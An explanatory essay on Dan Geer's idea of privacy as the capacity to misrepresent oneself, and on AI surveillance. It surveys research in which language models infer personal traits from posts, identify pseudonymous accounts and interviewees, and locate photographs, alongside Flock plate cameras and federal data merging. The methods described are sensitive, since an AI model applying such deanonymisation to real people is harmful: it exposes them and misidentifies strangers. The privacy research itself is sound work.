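# Dan Geer's right to be unobserved and AI surveillance

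## What Geer argued and where the argument came from

Dan Geer is an American computer security specialist who has argued since 1999 that people need the ability to mislead those who watch them. In *The Right to Be Unobserved*, a one-page column for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Geer (2015) called on people to reserve privacy rights explicitly against large institutions. The column is one of a series of short texts and speeches, most from 2013 to 2015, on what remains of privacy once sensors are cheap and institutions can combine their records. The argument is now relevant to AI surveillance, the use of machine learning to recognise people and draw conclusions about them, because software does much of the recognising and combining that once took human analysts.

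Geer came to privacy from engineering. At MIT, Geer's group ran the development arm of Project Athena, a campus-wide computing system that began in 1983. According to the security vendor Fortra, the staff there pioneered Kerberos, a system for verifying users' identities on a computer network. Geer later warned at length against identities that nobody can fake. Teresa Shea, a former director of signals intelligence at the US National Security Agency (NSA), says in The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer* that Geer has a Harvard doctorate in biostatistics and spent many years as chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the venture firm that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

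In 2003 Geer and six co-authors published *Cyber Insecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a paper on software monoculture. When most computers run the same software, one flaw exposes nearly all of them at once. Nussbaum's *Dan Geer Keynote on “Intelligence” and His Remarkable Body of Work* calls the paper one of the more controversial security analyses of the past twenty years. OWASP, a software security foundation, names Geer as the paper's principal author. Geer's writing on privacy shows the same distrust of sheer size.

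Geer (2014) told the audience of *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* that the opinions were his own, that he held no security clearance, and that he worked only from open sources. By his account, the speeches were not an insider's disclosures, despite his post at In-Q-Tel.

### The argument

Geer argued that privacy used to depend on others being unable to observe a person, such as someone behind a closed door, or unable to identify a person they could observe, such as a stranger in a crowd. He thought technology had removed both protections.

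In *We Are All Intelligence Officers Now*, Geer (2014) argued that observability, meaning how much of a life others can sense and record, had grown because sensors had become cheap and worked from further away. He put the range of face recognition at 500 metres, iris recognition at 50 and heartbeat recognition at 5, and added that a phone's motion sensor can identify its owner by gait. He gave no reference for the figures. He argued that identifiability, meaning how easily others can tie a record to a particular person, had also grown because each person's trail of data is unique. Data fusion then combines separate records to reveal things about a person that no single record reveals. Geer based this argument on sensors, storage and data fusion, and did not use machine learning as a premise.

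Staying out of the system does not restore the old protection. Geer withheld his number when he made calls, but his friends and family assumed any unknown caller was him because nobody else they knew withheld theirs. He had never uploaded a photograph, but other people had photographed him and tagged the pictures.

At this point, Geer said, people divide by temperament. Optimists and those who run the apparatus will look to rules of procedure under a government they trust or control. Pessimists and tinkerers will want something they can do for themselves, and will arrive at Geer's own definition of a state of privacy, which is "the effective capacity to misrepresent yourself".

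A legal permission to use a false name does not give someone an *effective* capacity if a camera recognises the face anyway. A *capacity* also need not be in use, and Geer said that he might rarely misrepresent himself but wanted the choice. By misrepresentation he meant feeding disinformation to watchers so that their data fusion fails. One of his examples is paying a therapist in cash under an assumed name. The patient is still observed, because the receptionist sees a face and the clinic keeps a record, but the record does not link to the patient's bank account or insurance file.

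Geer distrusted privacy rules partly because of how he defined trust. He extended it only to those against whom he had effective recourse, and an ordinary person has little recourse against an intelligence agency. His distrust also came from what citizens ask of governments. They demand that disasters never recur, but prevention requires proof that nothing bad is under way, and nobody can supply that proof without broad surveillance. The government that would administer the privacy rules therefore has a standing reason to collect data, and Geer expected falling storage prices to remove the last practical limit on collection.

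He also argued that lawmakers live without a private moment and are drawn from people who never expected privacy or gave it up long ago, so looking to them for rescue is "absurd". This is by far the weakest of his reasons, because in the same speech he called medical privacy rules helpful, and those rules rest on an act of Congress.

The science fiction writer David Brin had proposed an alternative that requires no deception, in which everyone can watch everyone and citizens can surveil governments and companies as freely as the reverse. Geer countered with an objection from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. If power grows exponentially with information, whoever holds slightly more data has far more power, and an equal right to look does not produce equal power. Brin (2013), in *Deep insights on info age problems*, replied that Schneier had never supported the exponential claim with research,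 and that citizens can pool their money in organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union, which hire lawyers and technical experts to do the watching. Brin has a point about the evidence. A few months later, Geer said only that the effect "might even be a polynomial" and that time would tell.

### The texts from 1999 to 2015

Geer defended people's ability to misrepresent themselves before he began to worry about sensors. On 20 May 1999 Geer (1999) told a smart-card industry symposium in Washington that people must reserve privacy rights so that they can misrepresent themselves to institutions against which they have no other defence. He argued then that big business, big government and even big religion tend towards predatory behaviour because they are big, and that the Internet was driving the greatest economic concentration in history.

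Geer also argued from risk management. A person's exposure grows with the number of personal facts in circulation multiplied by the number of people who might receive them, so doubling both quadruples the risk, while the benefit seldom grows as fast. Disclosure is also irreversible. A society that protects privacy too strongly can relax later, but nobody can take back a fact once it is out. He therefore wanted the law to adopt a rule from secure system design and forbid all acquisition and use of personal information unless the person has explicitly permitted it. In 1999, Geer wanted both legal rules and the ability to mislead.

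Geer was using the vocabulary of his later argument by early 2013. The keywords for *Identity as Privacy* (Geer, 2013), another one-page column, include observability, identifiability and misrepresentation. In its one-sentence abstract, Geer predicts that privacy, not money, will determine the class structure of the future.

That June Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began to disclose the agency's mass collection of communications. In October Geer gave the keynote at a security symposium at UNC Charlotte, and Bogstad (2013) circulated a link to the text in *Dan Geer on privacy vs. security in the modern age*. Schneier presented the speech in *Dan Geer Explains the Government Surveillance Mentality* as explaining why an agency would want to collect everything. Geer had worked for a data-protection company whose software recorded every operation on a customer's data, and he argued from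 that example. He said that only a complete record lets anyone state what did *not* happen, and that a president who promises "never again" needs omniscience because he is asking for the same kind of proof about a whole country.

In the Charlotte talk, Geer also predicted that identity will stop being something a person asserts ("My name is Dan") and become something that others observe ("Sensors confirm that is Dan"). Warden (2013) highlighted this remark in *Trade Offs in Cyber Security by Dan Geer*. If Geer is right, a false name alone will not protect anyone whom a camera can recognise.

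Geer delivered *We Are All Intelligence Officers Now* on 28 February 2014 at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting in San Francisco. Goldsmith (2014) notes in *Three Speeches on Cybersecurity by Dan Geer* that he also spoke around that time at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and at the NSA. The RSA speech contains the definition of privacy as a capacity to misrepresent. In it, Geer also argued that people who wear cameras, tag friends or fill their houses with wireless sensors are collecting intelligence on one another, and he called the result "a society of informants". But he presented his central premise, that observed data kills both of the older kinds of privacy, as a supposition.

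On 6 August 2014, Geer gave the keynote *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* at Black Hat, a conference for hackers and security researchers in Las Vegas. He now asserted what he had earlier only supposed, in much the same words. The change came from further argument rather than new measurements, since neither speech includes a test of how often fusion succeeds in identifying people. The keynote also added a political conclusion, as Geer, a self-declared pessimist, wanted a government rule on privacy. One of his ten policy proposals is headed "Right to be forgotten -- YES". In it he endorsed the European right of that name, which lets people have certain personal information erased or removed from search results, as a small step that does not go far enough. The phrase "right to be unobserved" does not appear in the keynote.

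Geer used the phrase "the right to be unobserved" as the title of his July-August 2015 column. The abstract repeats the 1999 sentence almost word for word: people must reserve privacy rights explicitly so that they can "misrepresent ourselves to those against whom we have no other defense". The title and abstract describe slightly different things, since a person who misrepresents himself leaves a false record rather than no record. The title is better read as a name for the rights Geer wanted people to reserve than as a definition of them.

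Geer came closer to explaining the wish behind the title in an October 2015 interview, which Strategic Study India (2015) reposted. He wanted to decide for himself whether he was seen or heard. He distinguished privacy, which others give, from secrecy, which people take for themselves, and attributed the interest in encryption to people falling back on secrecy when they realise that nobody will give them privacy.

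### What came from security and intelligence work

Traffic analysis means learning about people from who communicates with whom, when and how much, without reading the content. An observer who sees someone call a cancer clinic, and then two siblings and a life insurer within the hour, can guess that the caller has cancer. Geer ranked this above reading the messages. If he had the parties, times, places, order and length of someone's communications, he said, "then I know you"; with only undated and unaddressed text, "I am an archaeologist, not a case officer". He thought marketing firms were fast catching up with intelligence agencies at traffic analysis.

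Geer did not regard encryption as enough because it hides content but leaves the pattern of contact visible. Patterns within encrypted traffic can also reveal information, so Geer suggested never sending the same message twice, since an observer could correlate the two. People who cannot hide these patterns can still try to falsify them.

Security work also taught Geer to start from how much effort an opponent must make. In the passages Schneier quotes, an attacker has to find a new method only once, while a defender must guard forever against every method found so far. Geer believed attackers had gained the advantage some time before. In the keynote, he applied this to personal information, arguing that because offence beats defence, it is utopian to expect anyone to stop information from leaking, and that the way to counter leaks is disinformation.

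The asymmetry may not then work in the individual's favour. A watcher with many independent sensors may need only one true link between two records, while the person who misrepresents has to keep all the false records consistent. Geer's own example from espionage supports this doubt. He said that intelligence services were finding it increasingly hard to craft good cover, and that if he ran field operations he would "borrow" the identity of a suitable real person before he would fabricate one. He spoke without inside knowledge, but if professionals were struggling, privacy by his definition was already shrinking for everyone else in 2014.

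The remaining habit is to treat every security tool as dual-use, meaning that it can do harm as well as protect. Some defensive products copy what happens on a customer's machine to the vendor, who combines data from many customers to catch attacks sooner. Geer pointed out that the same product could search the documents people write as easily as machine code. On this view, a system should be judged by what it makes possible, whatever its operator intends. Tools of misrepresentation are also dual-use, since a false name that shields a patient will also shield a fraudster. Geer accepted that in 1999, when he treated the possibility of crime as something people must accept in order to be free.

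### How it differs from older ideas of privacy

In October 2017 Geer and Andrew Burt, chief privacy officer at the data company Immuta, published an op-ed in the *New York Times*. They call 15 December 1890 and 23 May 2017 the most important days in the history of privacy in the opening, which the blogger Dissent (2017) reproduced in *The End of Privacy*. The first marks privacy's creation as a legal concept, and the second symbolises something close to its end. On 23 May 2017 Google announced that it would match card purchases in shops with what its users did online, which is data fusion on a very large scale.

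In 1890 the *Harvard Law Review* published "The Right to Privacy" by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers. Snapshot photography and a gossiping press alarmed them, and they asked courts to protect a "right to be let alone" through damages and sometimes injunctions. Brandeis used the phrase again in 1928, as a Supreme Court justice, in a dissent on wiretapping. Geer quoted a version of it near the start of the 1999 speech.

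Warren and Brandeis placed a duty on other people and relied on a court to enforce it. That works when the victim can find out who intruded and can afford to sue. Geer doubted both conditions because much of the data collection goes unnoticed and few individuals can take on the institutions that do it. The capacity to misrepresent does not depend on the watcher being known, law-abiding or within reach of a court.

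Another tradition treats privacy as control over information about oneself. Geer drew on it in 1999 through the cypherpunk Eric Hughes, who defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. That kind of control assumes that others get information about a person from that person. But they can record someone's gait or heartbeat, or use a friend's photographs, without the person disclosing anything, so Geer later defined privacy in terms of making the data unreliable rather than withholding it.

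The drawback of this definition is that it leaves out some invasions of privacy. If a neighbour films a woman through her bedroom window, she has suffered a wrong that Warren and Brandeis would recognise, even if the film ends up under someone else's name. By Geer's test she has lost no privacy, because fusion has failed.

Papers, Please! (2014), a site that campaigns against demands for identification, responded to Geer by asking whether using several identities is really misrepresentation. The word implies a single true record from which the others depart, but someone who writes fiction under one name and sees a doctor under another may be deceiving nobody who has a claim to know. People also differ in their capacity to misrepresent themselves, since cash, spare time and technical skill all make it easier to mislead a watcher. This gives some substance to Geer's forecast of a class structure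 built on privacy.

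## How combined records identify people, and what AI adds

### From a sensor to a name

Identifying someone from scattered records takes several steps. A device senses something, somebody keeps the record, software links it to other records, and a person or a program draws a conclusion. In the RSA speech, Geer told the audience to assume that public buildings would soon switch to LED lights containing a camera, a microphone, pollution sensors, a wireless connection and a network address for each lamp. Owners who install these lights for cheap lighting and a tax credit also get a sensor network.

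Geer thought that at some point in the previous five to ten years, keeping everything had become much cheaper than choosing what to delete. A record that means nothing today may therefore still exist when another record turns up that explains it.

Most recordings are not linked to a name at first. Geer mentioned that newish cars broadcast four unique radio identifiers, one from each tyre valve. A roadside receiver can detect only that the same four tyres have passed twice, but if the driver once pays by card beside such a receiver, the payment links their name to every earlier sighting. Recognition by face, iris or gait makes this link even easier, because people always carry those identifiers with them.

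Opting out fails for two reasons. The first is that refusing is itself an attribute, and a rare one can identify a person. When Geer withheld his caller ID, his friends and family knew the call was from him because very few people in their circle did the same. If half of his friends also hid their numbers, they could infer little from a hidden number. Geer compared this to a linear equation with N−1 degrees of freedom, because once everyone else has shown a number, the call without one can only be from him.

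The second reason is that other people do the recording, as they did with the tagged pictures of Geer. He said that more than three billion new photographs went online each month. The same happens with private messages. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) analysed Instagram messages that 80 American adolescents had donated for research. The donors had written only 31.6% of the 2.41 million messages. The rest came from 7,970 conversation partners who had not joined the study and had no part in the decision to donate, although the researchers removed names before the analysis.

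### How few facts are enough

Suppose a watcher knows several attributes of an unknown person in a population of N people. If the attributes are independent, and a share p1 of the population has the first, a share p2 the second, and so on, then about N × p1 × p2 × ... people have all of them.

In a population of 1,000,000, an attribute shared by 1 in 100 people would leave 10,000 candidates. Adding a second shared by 1 in 50 would leave 200, and a third shared by 1 in 200 would leave one. None of these attributes is remarkable, and a person might mention all three in an afternoon.

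"One" is an average here. Even when the watcher knows that the person is among the million, about one other person can be expected to fit by chance, and the probability that nobody else fits is only about 37%. A watcher who relies on only three attributes can therefore easily pick the wrong person. A fourth attribute shared by 1 in 100 people raises the probability that nobody else fits to about 99%.

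The same calculation can be done in bits, the unit of information. An attribute with frequency p carries log2(1/p) bits, so the three attributes carry 6.64, 5.64 and 7.64 bits. Combining the attributes multiplies their frequencies and so adds their bits, for a total of about 19.9, which is what it takes to single out one person in a million.

Correlated attributes narrow the pool less than independent ones. Suppose the first attribute is being a hospital nurse, the second is working nights, and half of all nurses work nights. The second attribute then contributes one bit rather than 5.64, cutting the 10,000 candidates to 5,000 instead of 200, and the third leaves 25.

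Real populations behave much as the formula predicts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. Birth date and gender alone sort people into more than 50,000 groups, and most US postcodes hold fewer people than that. The paper also cites a study of mobile phone records in which a person's location at four points in time was enough to single out 95% of people.

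### Whether fused data are "multiplicative"

Burt and Geer claim in *Flat Light* (2018) that the power of combined data "is not additive, it is multiplicative", and they compare it to compound interest.

Each new fact about a person can cut the pool of possible matches by a large fraction, while the information about them simply adds up. The pool cannot shrink below one person, so the effect does not keep growing as compound interest does. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reran a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. It drew 1,000 users and gave a conventional matching program a few of one user's ratings, with the stars and dates deliberately blurred. The program picked out the right user 56.0% of the time from two ratings, 90.5% from four, 96.7% from six and 98.3% from eight. After the first few facts, further ones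 tell a watcher more about the person but hardly help to establish who it is.

The arithmetic is also relevant to Schneier's worry that slightly more data gives far more power. A watcher with 17 bits of information about someone in a population of a million has about eight candidates, and three more bits reduce that to about one. A small lead in data therefore matters a great deal when the watcher is close to identifying one person, but very little when many candidates remain.

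Burt and Geer may have meant insight rather than identification. The number of possible combinations does grow faster than the number of records. For example, 10 records make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. But most pairs reveal nothing, and the paper gives no measurement of how many reveal something.

### Why consent at collection is uninformed

Burt and Geer's argument about consent is better, and unlike Geer's 2014 speeches, it relies on machine learning. Data scientists cannot say what inferences a model will produce until they have trained it on the data. The people who generate the data know even less, so they cannot know what they are giving away. Burt and Geer conclude that privacy rules based on consent are "destined to fail in the aggregate".

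In 2018, some 1,900 people joined an academic survey and shared their Twitter usernames with the researchers. Seven years later, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave the 1,384 usernames that still worked to chatbots that could browse the web, and asked for each person's age, gender, class and politics. The participants had already reported those four traits, so the researchers learned nothing new about them. But nobody who shared a username in 2018 could have considered what such a chatbot would do with it. People may find it just as hard to foresee what their own chats with AI might reveal. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that these conversations can reveal unexpected things once someone combines them with other disclosures.

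The argument defeats the open-ended consent that most online services ask for, but not every kind of consent. A patient who lets a hospital examine a scan only for a fracture knows well enough what the agreement covers.

Burt and Geer support the argument with two examples, and neither is good evidence. One is the story that the retailer Target worked out from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant before her family knew. It comes from a 2012 *New York Times Magazine* article, in which a father complained to a shop about baby coupons and later apologised. This is a single anecdote about a correct guess. There is no count of the women who got the same coupons and were not pregnant, and a shop that posts enough baby coupons will reach some pregnant teenagers by luck.

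The other is a 2016 claim by researchers that they could tell from a face, with nearly 90% accuracy, whether someone had committed a crime. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov objected in a 2017 essay, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, that the convicts in the published examples were frowning and the other men faintly smiling, so the program may have learned to detect expressions. Even if the accuracy were real, it would be of little use. Suppose 1 person in 100 is an offender and the program is right about 90% of offenders and 90% of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 900 offenders and 9,900 others, so eleven out of every twelve people flagged would be innocent.

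### What models infer from ordinary text

The newer experiments are much better evidence. They concern three distinct effects of AI. Models can read material that was safe only because nobody had time to go through it, a protection known as practical obscurity. They can also link records that older programs could not compare, and infer facts that nobody recorded.

Research on attribute inference with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, grew quickly in 2023. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Overall, GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of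 attributes, ranging from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income.

"Correct" here meant that the model agreed with the researchers, who had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. They never asked the users, and they scored only the labels they were fairly certain of. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 read posts nearly as well as a careful human, at a hundredth of the cost by the researchers' estimate, but it is weaker evidence that either was right about the users.

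Alizadeh and colleagues could check their models' guesses against people's own answers. Both models scored above 50% on every trait, except for one model on politics. The researchers call this well above chance, but chance is a weak comparison here because they had merged three of the five answers on class into "middle class" and three of the five on politics into "moderate". Always guessing the middle category might have scored as well on those two traits.

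Inner states are harder to infer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that first guesses were right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred attributes, but accuracy fell to 39.6% for how often a person receives social or emotional support.

Ding and colleagues' study of adolescents' messages suggests why. They had ten models read 30 days of each participant's messages and predict that person's answers to eight questionnaires. For talk about mental health, online discrimination and hostile treatment by peers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.27 to 0.38 under the better search method. For the other five, which included feeling supported and having a sense of belonging, it was between −0.23 and 0.06. The predictions for these five often looked close to the actual scores, but they were so similar across participants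 that they barely distinguished one adolescent from another.

A kind message shows that someone offered support, but not that the recipient felt supported. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the limit to the data rather than the models. They tested only models that they could run on their own secure machines, so a stronger one might do better. But when they gave the models more relevant messages, predictions improved on most questionnaires and got worse on support, which is hard to explain if the obstacle was that the models read poorly.

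### Linking accounts to people

De-anonymisation is harder than attribute inference because it must identify one particular person. Lermen and colleagues took 987 people who had publicly linked their LinkedIn page to an account on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names and links from the forum accounts and tested whether software could find each person among about 89,000 users. The baseline, a version of the old Netflix attack, compared 332 fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, while the language models could use anything a person had written.

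Recall is the share of people the system correctly finds, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. At 99% precision, the baseline had a recall of 0.1% and the language models 45.1%. A larger pool of candidates lowered recall less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Identifying someone in a pool 89 times as large takes only about 6.5 more bits of information, and most of the people the system could find had evidently disclosed that much.

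People who disclose less are harder to identify. In a second test, Lermen and colleagues used only what 9,781 Reddit users had said about films, and split each user's posts into two artificial accounts. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who mentioned a single film in both accounts and 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more. The LinkedIn figures probably overstate the danger to careful people, as Lermen and colleagues accept, because they come from people who had publicly linked their two accounts and so were not hiding.

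Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested models that can search the open web. They generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed direct identifiers, and asked 15 model configurations who was speaking. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Without web access, three models still named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews, using what they had learned in training, so deleting a web page does not necessarily prevent identification.

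The rate was far lower for real interviews. Wen and Li searched 1,250 anonymised conversations that the AI company Anthropic had held with professionals and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this search used a smaller model and there was no list of true names to check against. But most of the gap is probably due to who was in the sample, since people who answer strangers' questions on Reddit under their real names have more information about themselves online than most office workers do.

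Models are also improving quickly. One comparison used 143 of the synthetic interviews that at least one configuration had already solved. GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, was right 42.0% of the time with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, was right 95.1% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

AI models do not always link records better than conventional software, though. In the Netflix test by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of users from two blurred ratings, while the conventional program identified 56.0% and Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%. The researchers also gave models pairs of datasets with an ordinary analytical task and no request to identify anyone, and Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. They also gave a web-searching model 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006. For ten of them, it proposed identities that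 the researchers could corroborate. Those users typed their queries two decades ago, which supports Geer's 1999 point that nobody can take back a disclosure.

### Locating photographs

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even after its location data has been removed. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 pictures around California, including staged selfies and views of private homes, and asked 13 AI models where each one was taken. They counted an answer as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet of the true location, the radius California law uses to define sensitive location data.

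The reasoning models among them averaged 11.6% with one guess and 15.0% with three. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with three. Excluding the Claude models, which often declined to answer, the reasoning models were precise about twice as often as 268 non-experts recruited online. The models did worse on pictures of homes than on selfies in public places, and worst on pictures where the clue was a reflection. The pictures come from one state and the researchers posed many of them, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

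*GeoAgent* (2026) reports that the best model located street scenes from around the world with a median error of 5 kilometres, compared with 996 for the human reference group. But no model had an average error below 900 kilometres. The gap between the median and the average means that a typical guess is close, but a minority are in the wrong country or on the wrong continent. Someone acting on a single guess cannot tell from the median whether that guess is close.

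### The wrong person

A wrong answer in these experiments is often the name of a real person. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how often that happens. Let π be the share of the people sought who are in the candidate pool at all. TPR is the share of those people whom the system names correctly, and FMR the share for whom it names somebody else. FPIR is the share of people outside the pool for whom it names anyone. Then:

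Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Suppose a system correctly names 50% of the people sought who are in the pool (TPR), gives 5% of them the wrong name (FMR), and gives a name to 1% of the people who aren't in the pool (FPIR). If everyone sought is in the pool, 91% of the names it gives are right. If only 1 in 100 is, only 32% are right with the same error rates, and about two out of three names belong to strangers.

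An operator can set a stricter threshold and accept fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could still find 9% of findable people at 90% precision if only 1 in 10,000 people were in the pool. Their test was too small to support that estimate. Reaching that precision would require no more than about one false match per million people outside the pool, and the test included only 5,000 such people. A system that made one false match per 10,000 would more often than not make none among 5,000, yet only about one in twelve of its matches would be right if 1 in 10,000 people were in the pool.

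In Wen and Li's interview experiment, only 18% to 45% of all the names proposed by the six strongest configurations were correct, but 89% to 97% of the names marked as high confidence were correct. A user who acts only on high-confidence names will therefore accuse far fewer strangers than one who acts on every name. When the right person had appeared in the search results but the model settled on another answer, it named a specific wrong individual 81.6% of the time.

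Models can make wrong inferences from even less data. Alizadeh and colleagues found that their models would guess the age, class and politics of the people behind suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were visible. Burt told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that data are never fully accurate and represent their subject only to some degree. A school that relied on the message-reading models could mark an adolescent as well supported because friends send kind messages, and turn its attention to other students.

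By Geer's test of privacy, a false match protects the person the watcher was looking for, because the attempt to combine that person's records has failed. The stranger who is blamed instead may not have written any of the text in question, and could not have prevented the match by withholding or falsifying anything.

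## How AI surveillance is used and whom it empowers

### Why Geer expected surveillance to grow

Geer gave two reasons for expecting surveillance to grow. One concerns what people demand of institutions, and the other concerns cost.

Geer told the RSA audience that a cave dweller faces a few familiar dangers: starvation, predators, disease and lightning. A society that depends on just-in-time deliveries and distant computers can fail in more ways than anyone can list. Its defenders cannot look for each failure separately, so they gather data broadly and search it for anything unusual.

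Even if prevention needs broad data, it doesn't follow that it needs data about people. In the Black Hat keynote, Geer himself recommended a voluntary reporting scheme for minor security failures, modelled on a US aviation scheme that the contractor MITRE set up in 2007. Airlines submit their near misses and get back anonymised safety reports, which requires no file on any passenger.

The case for watching people is stronger when those who pose a threat are hidden. Geer quoted Joel Brenner, a former NSA inspector general, who wrote that America's adversaries are now many and often hidden, so "we must find them before we can listen to them".

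Even a complete record cannot prove that nothing is wrong, because whoever reads it will miss things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plot is under way, and a system that reads every message would detect it nine times out of ten. If the system reports nothing, the chance of a plot falls to about 1.1%. A public that insists on zero risk will always have a reason to ask for more data, which supports Geer's prediction even though the data can never prove that there is no plot.

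Geer's second reason was that surveillance might become "too cheap to meter". In his view, the only way to control the many parts of a government is through their funding. If an agency can watch people without asking for an appropriation, the legislature loses this control and the executive gains power.

AI surveillance cameras are still expensive. Schneier (2026) quotes a report that MIT is spending over $3 million on more than 500 of them, or about $6,000 each. Denver and some other American cities are dropping their licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety, although they may buy similar ones from its competitor Axon. Elected officials can still refuse to buy new sensors, so Geer's budget argument works better for records that a government already holds.

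### What it costs to read everything

American banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Counts by fiscal year are higher. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million for 2024, and Olarte Moure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million for 2025. The different start dates cannot explain so large a gap, but the gap hardly affects the calculation below.

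In the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the finance writer Patrick McKenzie told a journalist that nobody reads 99.99% of these reports. He gave no source for the percentage. He argued that AI could now read them all.

The cost of having an AI model read the reports is the number of reports, times the average length of each, times the price of reading. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. If the average report runs to 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, and a model costs $1 per million tokens read, the 4.1 million reports contain 8.2 billion tokens and cost $8,200 to read. If the reports were twice as long and the model ten times as expensive, the bill would be $164,000. Asking the model to write a short verdict on each report would add to the cost, but not enough to make a large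 difference.

At five minutes each, reading the reports would take about 342,000 hours, a year's work for 190 people. The Treasury could have hired 190 readers, but not another 190 whenever an official thought of a new question. A model can reread the whole collection each time for a few thousand dollars. Having it read 50 reports about one man would cost ten cents. An office could pay these amounts without anyone in Congress noticing, as one would expect from Geer's argument.

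AI can read text at little cost, which removes the practical obscurity that had protected these reports. Obscurity had also protected much public speech. McKenzie, who once worked in corporate communications, recalled that companies scripted their executives for television but let them talk freely on podcasts, because hardly anyone would listen as far as minute 48. A journalist has since obtained transcripts of Hillary Clinton's entire podcast for less than a dollar. Prosecutors used to search seized documents for swear words and the names of crimes, but a model can read every paragraph and flag an admission that contains neither.

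People can end up in the FinCEN database on little evidence. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarises a FinCEN analysis of 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 that financial firms had linked to suspected human smuggling. About 97% came from money services businesses, such as money-transfer firms, and those reports covered $519 million, or roughly $8,000 each. FinCEN found that in 59% of them, the firm's grounds for suspicion included the lack of any verifiable family connection between sender and recipient. Someone who wires money to a friend abroad may fit that description.

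But reading is only the first stage of an investigation. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of the 4.1 million reports, investigators would have 41,000 false leads. McKenzie put the federal government's capacity around 1980 at about 100 complex prosecutions a year, and even a hundred times that number would leave most of the leads untouched. Officials would have to choose whom to pursue, and politics affects that choice. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes the bureau's work as advancing the administration's highest law enforcement and national security priorities.

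### Systems in use

Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles, and its software checks their plates against lists of wanted plates. In July 2026 Schneier quoted a writer whom police had arrested in a borrowed Range Rover. New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM had been reported stolen from a Los Angeles dealer. The police report left out the small middle digits, and Flock's software also missed them on passing cars, so it flagged the Range Rover's plate, 34 10 DTM, as stolen. With two digits missing, up to 100 plates fit the description. An officer told the writer that the cameras were tracking four more cars with matching plates around Minnesota that week.

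A mistake by police in Los Angeles led to an arrest in another state because departments across the country share the system. Flock replied that its software had correctly found the characters it was given. The company said police want alerts on partial plates because a partial plate is sometimes all they have, and that it trains officers to check each match. The officers' check, which is the only safeguard in this design, failed in this case.

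Police also use the cameras to look for people. The news site 404 Media reviewed search data and found at least hundreds of searches for individuals, such as "person on skateboard". Some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. The data don't show whether the software found the right person or what happened next.

Less is public about the tools of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) mentions recent scrutiny of tools being developed to identify people for deportation. ICE's use of financial records is much older. McKenzie cites an article from about twenty years ago in the agency's own magazine, according to which agents searched FinCEN's data about a million times a year, often to find someone's address, which has little to do with money laundering.

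*The AI State is a Surveillance State* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes a US State Department plan to use AI to examine foreign nationals' social media accounts for "terrorist sympathies". Shortly after the announcement, ICE agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a Palestinian student who had mediated between protesters and Columbia University. Khalil has said that the case rested on social media reports he did not write. Salvaggio offers no evidence that software selected Khalil, so only the timing suggests a link between the plan and the arrest.

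Salvaggio's main subject is the merging of federal records. By March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had gained access to personal data at several agencies and was claiming a right to individual tax records. It said its purpose was to find fraud and waste. A retired Social Security official said in a sworn declaration that one DOGE member wanted to work on the agency's data remotely, outside a secure environment. A federal judge ruled that merely asserting a greater risk of a breach at the Treasury was not enough for a preliminary injunction.

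This evidence shows that one team had access to many agencies' records, but not that anyone had built a file on each citizen. In the early 1970s a government committee warned that combining scattered records could produce such files, but was reassured because no structure existed for doing it. Salvaggio fears that an AI model trained on several agencies' data would amount to a single database. A model with permission to query each agency's database could assemble the same files without being trained on the records or moving them.

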